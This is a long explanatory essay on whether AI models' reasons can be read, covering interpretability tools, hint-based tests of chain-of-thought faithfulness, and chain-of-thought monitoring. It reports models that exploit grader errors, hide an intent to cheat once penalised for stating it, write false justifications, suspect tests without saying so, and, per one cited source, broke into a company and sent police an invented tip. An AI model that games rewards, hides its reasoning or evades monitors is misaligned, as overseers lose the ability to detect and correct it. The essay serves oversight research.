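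That division matters for control because nobody may have thought to write a probe for the aim a developer most needs to find. An autoencoder can suggest such an aim, but another method has to confirm it. Nanda's team now starts with a safety problem, picks a stand-in task that today's models can be tested on, and usually allows about two weeks for an idea to produce a result. He calls this pragmatic interpretability. In one problem on his list, which closely concerns a model's reasons, a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, and somebody has to establish whether it was confused or something worse, with strong enough evidence to make the developer respond.

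### Tracing a circuit

A list of features says what is present in a model at some moment, but a rationale also needs the steps between them. *Circuit tracing* tries to supply these. Researchers replace parts of the network with features that do approximately the same work, and then calculate how much each feature contributes to the ones after it:

contribution of feature i to feature j = fᵢ × wᵢⱼ

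Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from feature i to feature j. The input to feature j is the sum of these contributions plus a remainder that the features do not capture. If the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its link to "Texas" has a strength of 0.8, it contributes 2.4 to the input of "Texas". For a single prompt, this gives researchers something like the table of contributions that the loan formula allowed, but as with the modified loan program, they have to work it out again for the next prompt.

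Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Inside the model, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". If this account is right, suppressing "Texas" and putting "California" in its place should change the answer to Sacramento. Anthropic's researchers made that swap in 2025, and the answer changed as predicted. This is about as good as current evidence for a model's reasons gets. A model that had memorised the pair Dallas and Austin would give the same answer to the original question, so its output alone would not reveal the difference.

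The weakness is scale, since by April 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. Also, if features capture only part of what goes into a step, the real cause may lie in what they leave out.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata published on 15 October 2026 and calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made this evidence famous, and in the essay he withdraws the pessimistic view of neurons that he had helped to establish. He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability.

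Its best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists other pointed things that activate it, such as the corner of a pool table and the front of a bullet train, and notes that round shapes inhibit it. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

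He gives two explanations for the rest of the mess. The first is bad architecture. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements from later years, on the same data and at the same size, the share of easily readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent. The second is that neurons come to detect additional, related things during training. A neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the end result might think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

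His evidence for language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain obscure. His 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, that figure is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent, since the models and the measures both changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. The 1.7 per cent was for GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning. Sampling error could move that figure by about 4 points either way. The choice of what counts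 as one meaning, which Cammarata acknowledges affects the exact number, could move it a good deal more.

The companion paper relies less on that choice, because it tests descriptions by how useful they are. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and write a short description of each. A second model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and replaced it with a simulation written from the description. For strong firings, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

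Support also came from outside Goodfire, in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written under a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented something connected with the fact.

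Nanda said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. His more interesting objection, which Hindustan Times reports, is that neurons can mean something different in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Knowing what each neuron means on its own is therefore not enough to know what they mean together.

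Suppose that a decision depends on 50 neurons, that a researcher has a 0.9 probability of reading each one correctly, and that one mistake spoils her account of the decision. If the mistakes are independent, she gets the whole account right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 time in 200. At 0.97 for each neuron, it is about 1 time in 5. Cammarata would reject the assumption of independence. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer constrains its neighbours, so mistakes show up and the last answers are the easiest. He also says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right about both, understanding gets easier as models grow, contrary to what nearly everyone had assumed. So far he has shown this for individual neurons and for an image network, which he says is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He calls the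 larger conclusion, that this may be most of what people need, highly speculative.

The Goodfire results could also miss rare behaviour that matters for safety. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, and the model's average error on text rose by only 2.9 per cent. They reasonably infer that the strong activations account for most of the model's performance. But average error on ordinary text barely reflects something a model does once in ten thousand answers, and a hidden aim might affect its answers no more often than that.

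### Looking for a planted secret

The closest thing to a direct test of whether these methods find hidden aims is a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic's teams searched a model for a planted flaw. Researchers first taught the model about errors that automated graders make, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had picked up something like a general aim of pleasing graders. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim, using methods that included autoencoders, trick questions and searches through the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

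Access clearly helped, but the exercise cannot show how much of the help was due to interpretability, because the successful teams could also read the documents from which the model had learned its habit. An outside auditor may not have those documents, and the developer, who does, may not know what to look for if the model's aim arose by accident.

Later work goes some way towards separating the two. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a model before and after further training. The differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model, without seeing the data used in that training. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who only asked the model questions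 might have thought it was gone. As simple detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is much the same pattern that Nanda found with autoencoders.

### Using AI to read AI

Millions of features are too many for people to go through. Anthropic's answer is to have AI systems put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer V, receives an activation and writes a passage of text. The other, the reconstructor R, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. They train the pair to minimise

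‖a − R(V(a))‖²

The list of features in an ordinary autoencoder has become a paragraph of English, which anyone can read.

Anthropic used this method in a 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The texts pointed to cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its written output never mentioned one. The researchers confirmed these cases with independent methods before relying on them. They also had AI agents investigate models they had deliberately misaligned. Agents using this method did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the training data, which the human teams in 2025 had.

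However, the training rewards explanations from which R can rebuild the activation, not explanations that are true, as the researchers acknowledge. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that an explanation can contain enough information to regenerate an activation and still include false claims about it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took 40 conversations and compared the true account of each activation with eight alternatives, using another model to score how well each account fitted. When the alternatives were accounts of other activations, the true one won all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four claims falsified, the true one won only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The text therefore identifies its activation almost perfectly but gives very little protection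 against false details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. A false detail may be what matters most to a supervisor, for example if it concerns whether the model suspects a test.

More training does not fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training continues, the explanations become more useful for predicting what a model will do but also include more unsupported detail. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduced tests closer to an auditor's work, such as catching a model that has made something up without saying so. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some fell again with long training. Both papers propose improvements. For example, Chen trains the verbalizer to describe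 the whole range of activations that would fit a text, which slows the growth of invented detail.

The verbalizer may also be merely guessing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "text inversion", where a verbalizer can produce a good description by rewriting the text the model was processing, without learning anything from the activation. Researchers can control for this by training several copies of a model, each to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it, and giving every copy the same prompt. A verbalizer that named the right word for each copy could not have got it from the prompt.

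The method therefore requires us to trust the reader instead of the model, and the reader is a neural network as opaque as the one it reads. It begins as a copy of that network, so if the original had a hidden aim, the copy would start with the same aim, and nothing in the training objective is designed to remove it. An auditor can still use the reader as a source of leads to check by other means, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. But checking takes people and time, and AI was used because there was too much for people to read.

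One response is to change the model so that it becomes easier to read. The RECAP method in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trains the model alongside simple probes so that known facts stay legible in its activations. Goodfire goes further and uses probes to decide what to reward. Booth describes a set of maths puzzles that came with a file of answers and an instruction not to open it. Under ordinary training the models learned to open it almost every time, but penalties from a probe that detects cheating sharply reduced this. Goodfire has tried this only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. Its approach also conflicts with Amodei's warning against training on the scan.

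### When deception is rare

Suppose all these difficulties were solved well enough to build a very good detector, which catches 95 per cent of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest ones. Suppose also that 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million outputs, 100 are deceptive and 999,900 are honest. The detector flags 95 of the deceptive outputs and 9,999 of the honest ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 per cent, are correct.

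If a person needed five minutes for each alarm, the million outputs would cost about 840 hours of work, and long before the end she would have good reason to expect that the next alarm meant nothing. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 honest output in 10,000, which is a hundred times better. (Overall accuracy hides all this. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.)

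Adding another detector helps a great deal, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Here each new detector has the same error rates and looks only at what the earlier ones flagged:

| Per million outputs | Deceptive outputs still flagged | Honest outputs still flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two detectors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
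| Three detectors | 86 | 1 | 99% |

However, the three detectors together miss 14 deceptive outputs, where one missed 5. Additional detectors don't help if they all make the same mistakes. Three probes trained on the same collection of lies probably would, but a probe, a test of behaviour and a check of what the model did to a file would probably fail on different outputs.

All these figures assume known error rates, but researchers can measure those rates only on deception they recognise, most of which they staged. The 95 per cent may not hold for a model that deceives for its own purposes, and the 1 per cent may not hold for new kinds of honest work. The calculation is more favourable for an auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim than for a supervisor who must judge each output, because the auditor needs only one confirmed case.

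### Nanda's case for one layer among several

In 2025 Nanda argued that no method now in prospect will reliably find deception in systems far more capable than people, where "reliably" means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He and many of his colleagues had once believed that only interpretability could meet that standard. They reasoned that a clever deceiver can control everything it says but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

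Nanda accepts the part about behaviour but objects that people then hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools have errors of their own and miss things because of superposition, so a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nobody knows how much of a model people would have to understand, whether 90 per cent or 99.99, before such a result showed that the model was not deceptive. He thinks that high confidence about any complicated property of a complicated system, across situations nobody can foresee, is implausible in general. He allows that large numbers of AI researchers might change this, but does not claim to be able to forecast whether they will.

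He still wants interpretability used, for the reason in the table. It draws on evidence that behavioural tests do not use, so its mistakes should be at least partly different, and a deceptive system would have to get past both. He also thinks that the systems that come before superintelligence will be much easier to check, and that safeguards that work on them are worth having even if they later fail. Even for those systems, he thinks interpretability is probably not the first tool to use, and that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is easier.

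Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that advanced systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. A complete explanation of a network with billions of weights is about as complicated as the network, and a short one has to leave something out. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, as doubting in October 2024 that people will ever interpret what happens inside them, "for fundamental reasons", though he hopes to build systems that reach their answers through steps people can read. Chris Olah, who founded much of the field and works at Anthropic, has suggested that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's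 *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

The usual reply is that nobody needs a complete explanation. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda compared interpretability to biology, which has never completely explained an organism but is still very useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* traces the claim of impossibility to a belief that a system's quality and its readability must conflict, and recommends judging such claims one by one instead of dismissing the field. Chin and colleagues say that a decision-maker's model has to capture only the features that matter for control, which is consistent with this reply.

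That reply works well against Yampolskiy when people want to explain a particular decision. It works less well when they want a guarantee that a model has no dangerous aim, because the guarantee must also cover whatever the short explanation left out. Yampolskiy and Nanda nearly agree about such guarantees, but Nanda's reason is the practical risk that somebody missed something, while Yampolskiy thinks the limit is one of principle. If Cammarata's findings hold up, they count against both of them, since they suggest that much less is hidden than either supposes.

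### The 2027 target

Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but he gave no figure for "most" or "reliably". In the longer run, he wanted a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems.

By late 2026 developers have parts of such a checkup. They can probe for problems they have named in advance, and tools that read activations have found at least one thing in a release audit that the model's own words did not reveal. Auditors can find many of the flaws that other researchers plant. Almost none of this existed two years earlier, and work on neurons has advanced faster in one autumn than most people in the field expected.

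It is harder to tell whether a method detects "most problems", because that requires knowing how many problems a model has, and researchers know this only for the problems they planted. The evidence from 2026 on unplanted problems is not encouraging. Booth notes that in recent months models have broken into a multibillion-dollar company, interfered with government data and sent the police an invented tip about a murder, mostly to get better scores on tests, and that their makers did not notice at the time.

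## Can a model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. For that reason, Nanda recommends reading the chain of thought ahead of using interpretability. The chain of thought helps people keep control only if it reflects the reasons behind the model's actions, and a model can write a convincing account of a decision it reached in some other way.

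### Text as working memory

The best reason to take a chain of thought seriously is the way the models are built. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the *transformer*, which writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information through a fixed series of layers, from earlier to later. A later layer can get a result to an earlier one only by contributing to a token, which the whole network then processes when it chooses the next one.

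*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the text. If a network could perform three consecutive steps each time it chose a token, a calculation of 12 consecutive steps would need at least four tokens, and at least three of them would have to carry an intermediate result. Similarly, a person doing long multiplication on paper cannot finish if someone erases her working.

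The paper's 41 authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. They argue that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, probably require more planning than a model can do without writing it down. They call this the *necessity* to think out loud. If they are right, a monitor (usually another AI model) that reads the chain of thought could catch the plan. On easier tasks a model may still write down its reasoning out of *propensity*, but this is much less reliable for monitoring.

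The way companies train reasoning models also helps. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a good final answer and lets it write whatever text leads there. A model that writes "let's hack" before it cheats isn't penalized for writing it unless the text is scored too. By contrast, an ordinary chatbot asked to think step by step has learned to make everything it writes look helpful and harmless. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that had swayed them.

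Korbak and colleagues draw only limited conclusions from this. A hard task forces some of the reasoning into the text, but the rest can stay in the activations, so the written part may look harmless even when the hidden part is not. A model could also use words with private meanings, though the researchers think this is unlikely for now because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Some dangerous acts may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

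### Planting a hint

Researchers test how often a chain of thought leaves out a real cause by adding a known cause to the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that these features changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

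The standard version uses multiple-choice questions. A researcher asks a question and the model answers B. She asks it again with a hint that the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model now answers C, she counts the hint as having influenced it and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The result is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

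In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the answers it influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of candour. In another experiment the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do so but acknowledged it less than 2 per cent of the time, and Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes that they often made up a false justification. This is more worrying than the first result, because a supervisor most wants to discover when a model has learned to exploit a loophole.

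*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. The hints changed about 29 per cent of the answers (10,276) in the intended direction. Young judged the chains of thought in two ways. In the first, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the text showed that the answer depended on the hint. In the second, a search for telling phrases settled some cases and three other models voted on the rest.

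| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by phrase search and vote | Acknowledged the hint, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | 7.7 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 20.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | 9.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% | 18.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% | 23.3 |
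| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% | 12.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% | 6.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | −2.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's, but this doesn't show that models became much more candid between 2025 and 2026. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Results also depend heavily on how acknowledgements are judged. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other. One likely reason is that a chain of thought can mention an expert's opinion, include a plan to check it, and then argue for the same answer. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge assessing whether the answer depended on the expert may not.

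A model's size predicted almost nothing about how often it acknowledged a hint, but the kind of hint made more difference. Models acknowledged the hint 35.5 per cent of the time when it was that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9 per cent when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 79.4 per cent when it was an answer key that somebody had obtained without permission. The last figure is fairly good news for a supervisor looking for cheating, although models still failed to mention the hint in about one case in five.

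The final answer is a much worse guide to a model's reasons than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A user who sees only the answer may therefore miss a cause that the developer could read in the log.

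### What the hint test can miss

A model can change its answer for reasons other than the hint, and the test may then count an honest chain of thought as unfaithful. Suppose a model wavers on a hard question. Over 30 attempts without a hint it answers C 6 times, and over 30 attempts with a hint to C it does so 21 times. The effect of the hint is

21/30 − 6/30 = 0.5

About 6 of the 21 answers would have been C anyway, so the hint caused only about 15. A perfectly candid model would name the hint as its reason in about 71 per cent of cases. Young asked each question only once with each hint and once without, so some of the answers counted as influenced may have matched the hint by chance.

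*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI dealt with this problem. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the planted cause and 30 times without it. It uses some of the runs to decide whether the cause had a real effect, and the others to measure what a monitor can detect. This correction removed a false alarm in one test of whether a model was deliberately underperforming. Monitoring had seemed to get worse late in training, but by then the model was mostly not underperforming, so there was little to detect.

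A hint can also shape a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, published in July 2026, that applied other measures of faithfulness to the explanations that had failed the hint test. By these measures, more than half of those explanations counted as faithful for some models. Similarly, a student who has seen the answer to a problem may look for a proof and find a valid one. Her written proof would describe the steps accurately but leave out what made her look for them.

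Researchers can also test the written steps directly by shortening a chain of thought or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same despite the mistake, the model was probably not relying on those steps. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on Claude models and found that the effect varied a good deal with the task. This fits the argument about working memory, which applies only to tasks too hard to do without writing.

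Korbak and colleagues make a related criticism of the usual tests. A model needs almost no written reasoning to follow a hint on a multiple-choice question, so the tests mostly measure its tendency to think out loud and provide little evidence of what it must write down to carry out a long plan.

### Monitoring without a complete account

A complete account of a model's reasoning is hard to get and harder to verify, so OpenAI instead measures *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can see. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the working.

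Monitoring can fail because the important information is missing from the text or because the monitor cannot understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the two separately, as *coverage* and *legibility*. OpenAI combines success and failure in one score:

score = share of bad cases that the monitor flags × share of good cases that it leaves alone

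The score multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor flags by the share of good cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags nothing scores 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags 90 per cent of the bad cases and leaves 80 per cent of the good ones unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Reading a model's chain of thought can help detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, an older model, could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading the chain of thought of a much stronger model. GPT-4o did far better than a monitor that saw only the stronger model's actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extended the comparison to 13 kinds of test and found the same advantage in almost every setting. It also found that models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor.

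The same research found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model was nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it used more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A company under pressure from competitors may not want to use the extra computing power.

More text does not always help the monitor, though. Exame reports a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an OpenAI model missed many more violations by a related model when it read the full chain of thought and the record of actions than when it read only the record. Nobody has explained why. The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications for actions it should have questioned, and models from one family may share blind spots.

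A model's failure to mention a thought is also weak evidence that it didn't have one. In an OpenAI study from November 2026, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. A developer who reads such a suspicion learns that the result may not carry over to ordinary use, but she cannot conclude from its absence that the model had none. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found the suspicion in the model's activations when its text never mentioned it.

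### Why grading the text is dangerous

Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability is fragile, because it depends on how companies train and build their models. The most obvious way to lose it is to reward a model for writing reasoning that looks good.

Suppose a model is learning to write programs and earns a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 40 per cent of the time, while tampering with the tests always passes. A developer notices the model writing about its tampering and has the automated grader subtract 1 whenever the chain of thought mentions tampering.

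| What the model does | Average reward before the change | Average reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers and writes nothing about it | 1 | 1 |

Before the change, nothing in training discouraged the confession. Afterwards, silent tampering earns the most reward, so the developer has removed the evidence of tampering without stopping it. If the model needed to write out its plan to tamper reliably, and silent tampering worked only 30 per cent of the time, honesty would earn more reward. So grading the text does the most damage where the model can misbehave without much written reasoning.

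*CoT Monitoring* reports OpenAI experiments in which a model penalised for showing an intention to cheat in its chain of thought learned to hide the intention and went on cheating at a significant rate. A grader that penalises tampering with the tests, for example by checking whether the test files have changed, would reduce the reward for both open and hidden cheating without penalising the chain of thought.

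Guan and colleagues say OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought. Guidelines the company published on 29 September 2026 recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

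In practice the separation has failed several times. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chains of thought during some of its recent models' training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. Anthropic made the same mistake in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that this error went unnoticed for a long time.

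OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little harm, because seeing the text had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability stayed about the same. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern he felt on learning of the mistake. But he described a case the evidence could not rule out. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 1 of every 1,000 affected attempts, or about 15 of every million attempts overall, and the grader marked it down only then. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its score on the usual tests stayed the same.

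The reviewer put the chance that the mistake had suppressed signs of misalignment in this way at perhaps 3 per cent. Whether such a small pressure matters depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. In OpenAI's experiments, larger numbers of graded examples did not change several properties of the text, but he noted that a rare confession might be easier to change.

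Hiding a model's reasoning from graders does not remove all the pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give acceptable answers can also affect its reasoning. A developer may reward short reasoning to save money, and the model may drop the steps a monitor needs. New models often learn from the output of older ones and may inherit their habits. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that companies show chains of thought to users, because embarrassing passages would give the companies a motive to clean them up.

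Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose making models easier to monitor by rewarding chains of thought that help a reader predict the model's answer. The method uses no monitor, so there is none for the model to learn to fool. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But a false justification for answer C also predicts answer C, so agreement between the text and the answer doesn't show that the text names the cause. The improvement therefore needs checking with planted causes that the training did not cover.

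### A safeguard that may weaken

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability declined during training, a company might go back to an earlier version. They also warned that new architectures could let models do long reasoning in their activations without writing it down.

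OpenAI has followed some of this advice and publishes monitorability results with its models. At first they were reassuring. In March 2026 it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This lack of control helps monitoring because a model that cannot control its reasoning text will have difficulty hiding anything there. But in September, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

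OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Better initial training and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. They still conclude that models will keep becoming harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, whereas Cammarata expects the opposite for neurons.

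### Asking a model about itself

A supervisor could also ask a model why it did something. The answer is weaker evidence than a chain of thought, because the model writes it after the decision, so the decision cannot have depended on it.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

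The description gives a correct method for addition, but not the one this model used. The model learned to explain arithmetic from texts that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately during training. Its explanation could therefore be wrong without any intent to deceive. The clerk in the loan example may likewise have blamed the applicant's savings without meaning to mislead anyone.

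Models may still have some access to their own states. Young cites research showing that they can often predict whether they will answer a question correctly. *Looking Inward*, a 2024 paper, tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind of data. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, but only on simple tasks.

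Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested this more directly in 2025. He steered a model towards a concept while it was running and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. He knew the right answer because he had put the concept there. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. This suggests that its reports were sometimes based on its internal state, but a supervisor who relied on them would have missed about four injections in five.

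OpenAI has tried asking models about their conduct instead of their internal states. After a model had answered, researchers asked it questions such as whether it had used a hint or done anything "sketchy", with its earlier reasoning still available to it. Monitors then did better, particularly when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. But most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought the model wrote while considering the question. Monitors that saw only its reply improved less, and OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming with the user.

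## Do explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes?

A true explanation of a machine's reasons is a safeguard only if it helps a supervisor judge the machine more accurately. Researchers usually test this by giving some people a machine's advice and others the same advice with an explanation. Most of these experiments use simple on-screen tasks, such as pricing a flat, and their results are mostly discouraging. A study of a self-driving car, published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, had more encouraging results and was closer to real supervision.

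### A car that displays its reasons

A self-driving car's *planner* is the program that chooses where the car goes next. It takes a summary of the scene from the cameras and laser sensors, scores possible routes and picks the one with the highest score. If the planner is a neural network, the safety driver, who sits behind the wheel during tests to take over in an emergency, can see the car brake without knowing why.

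Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, tried to solve this with an add-on called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described an early version in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes labelled with concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle".

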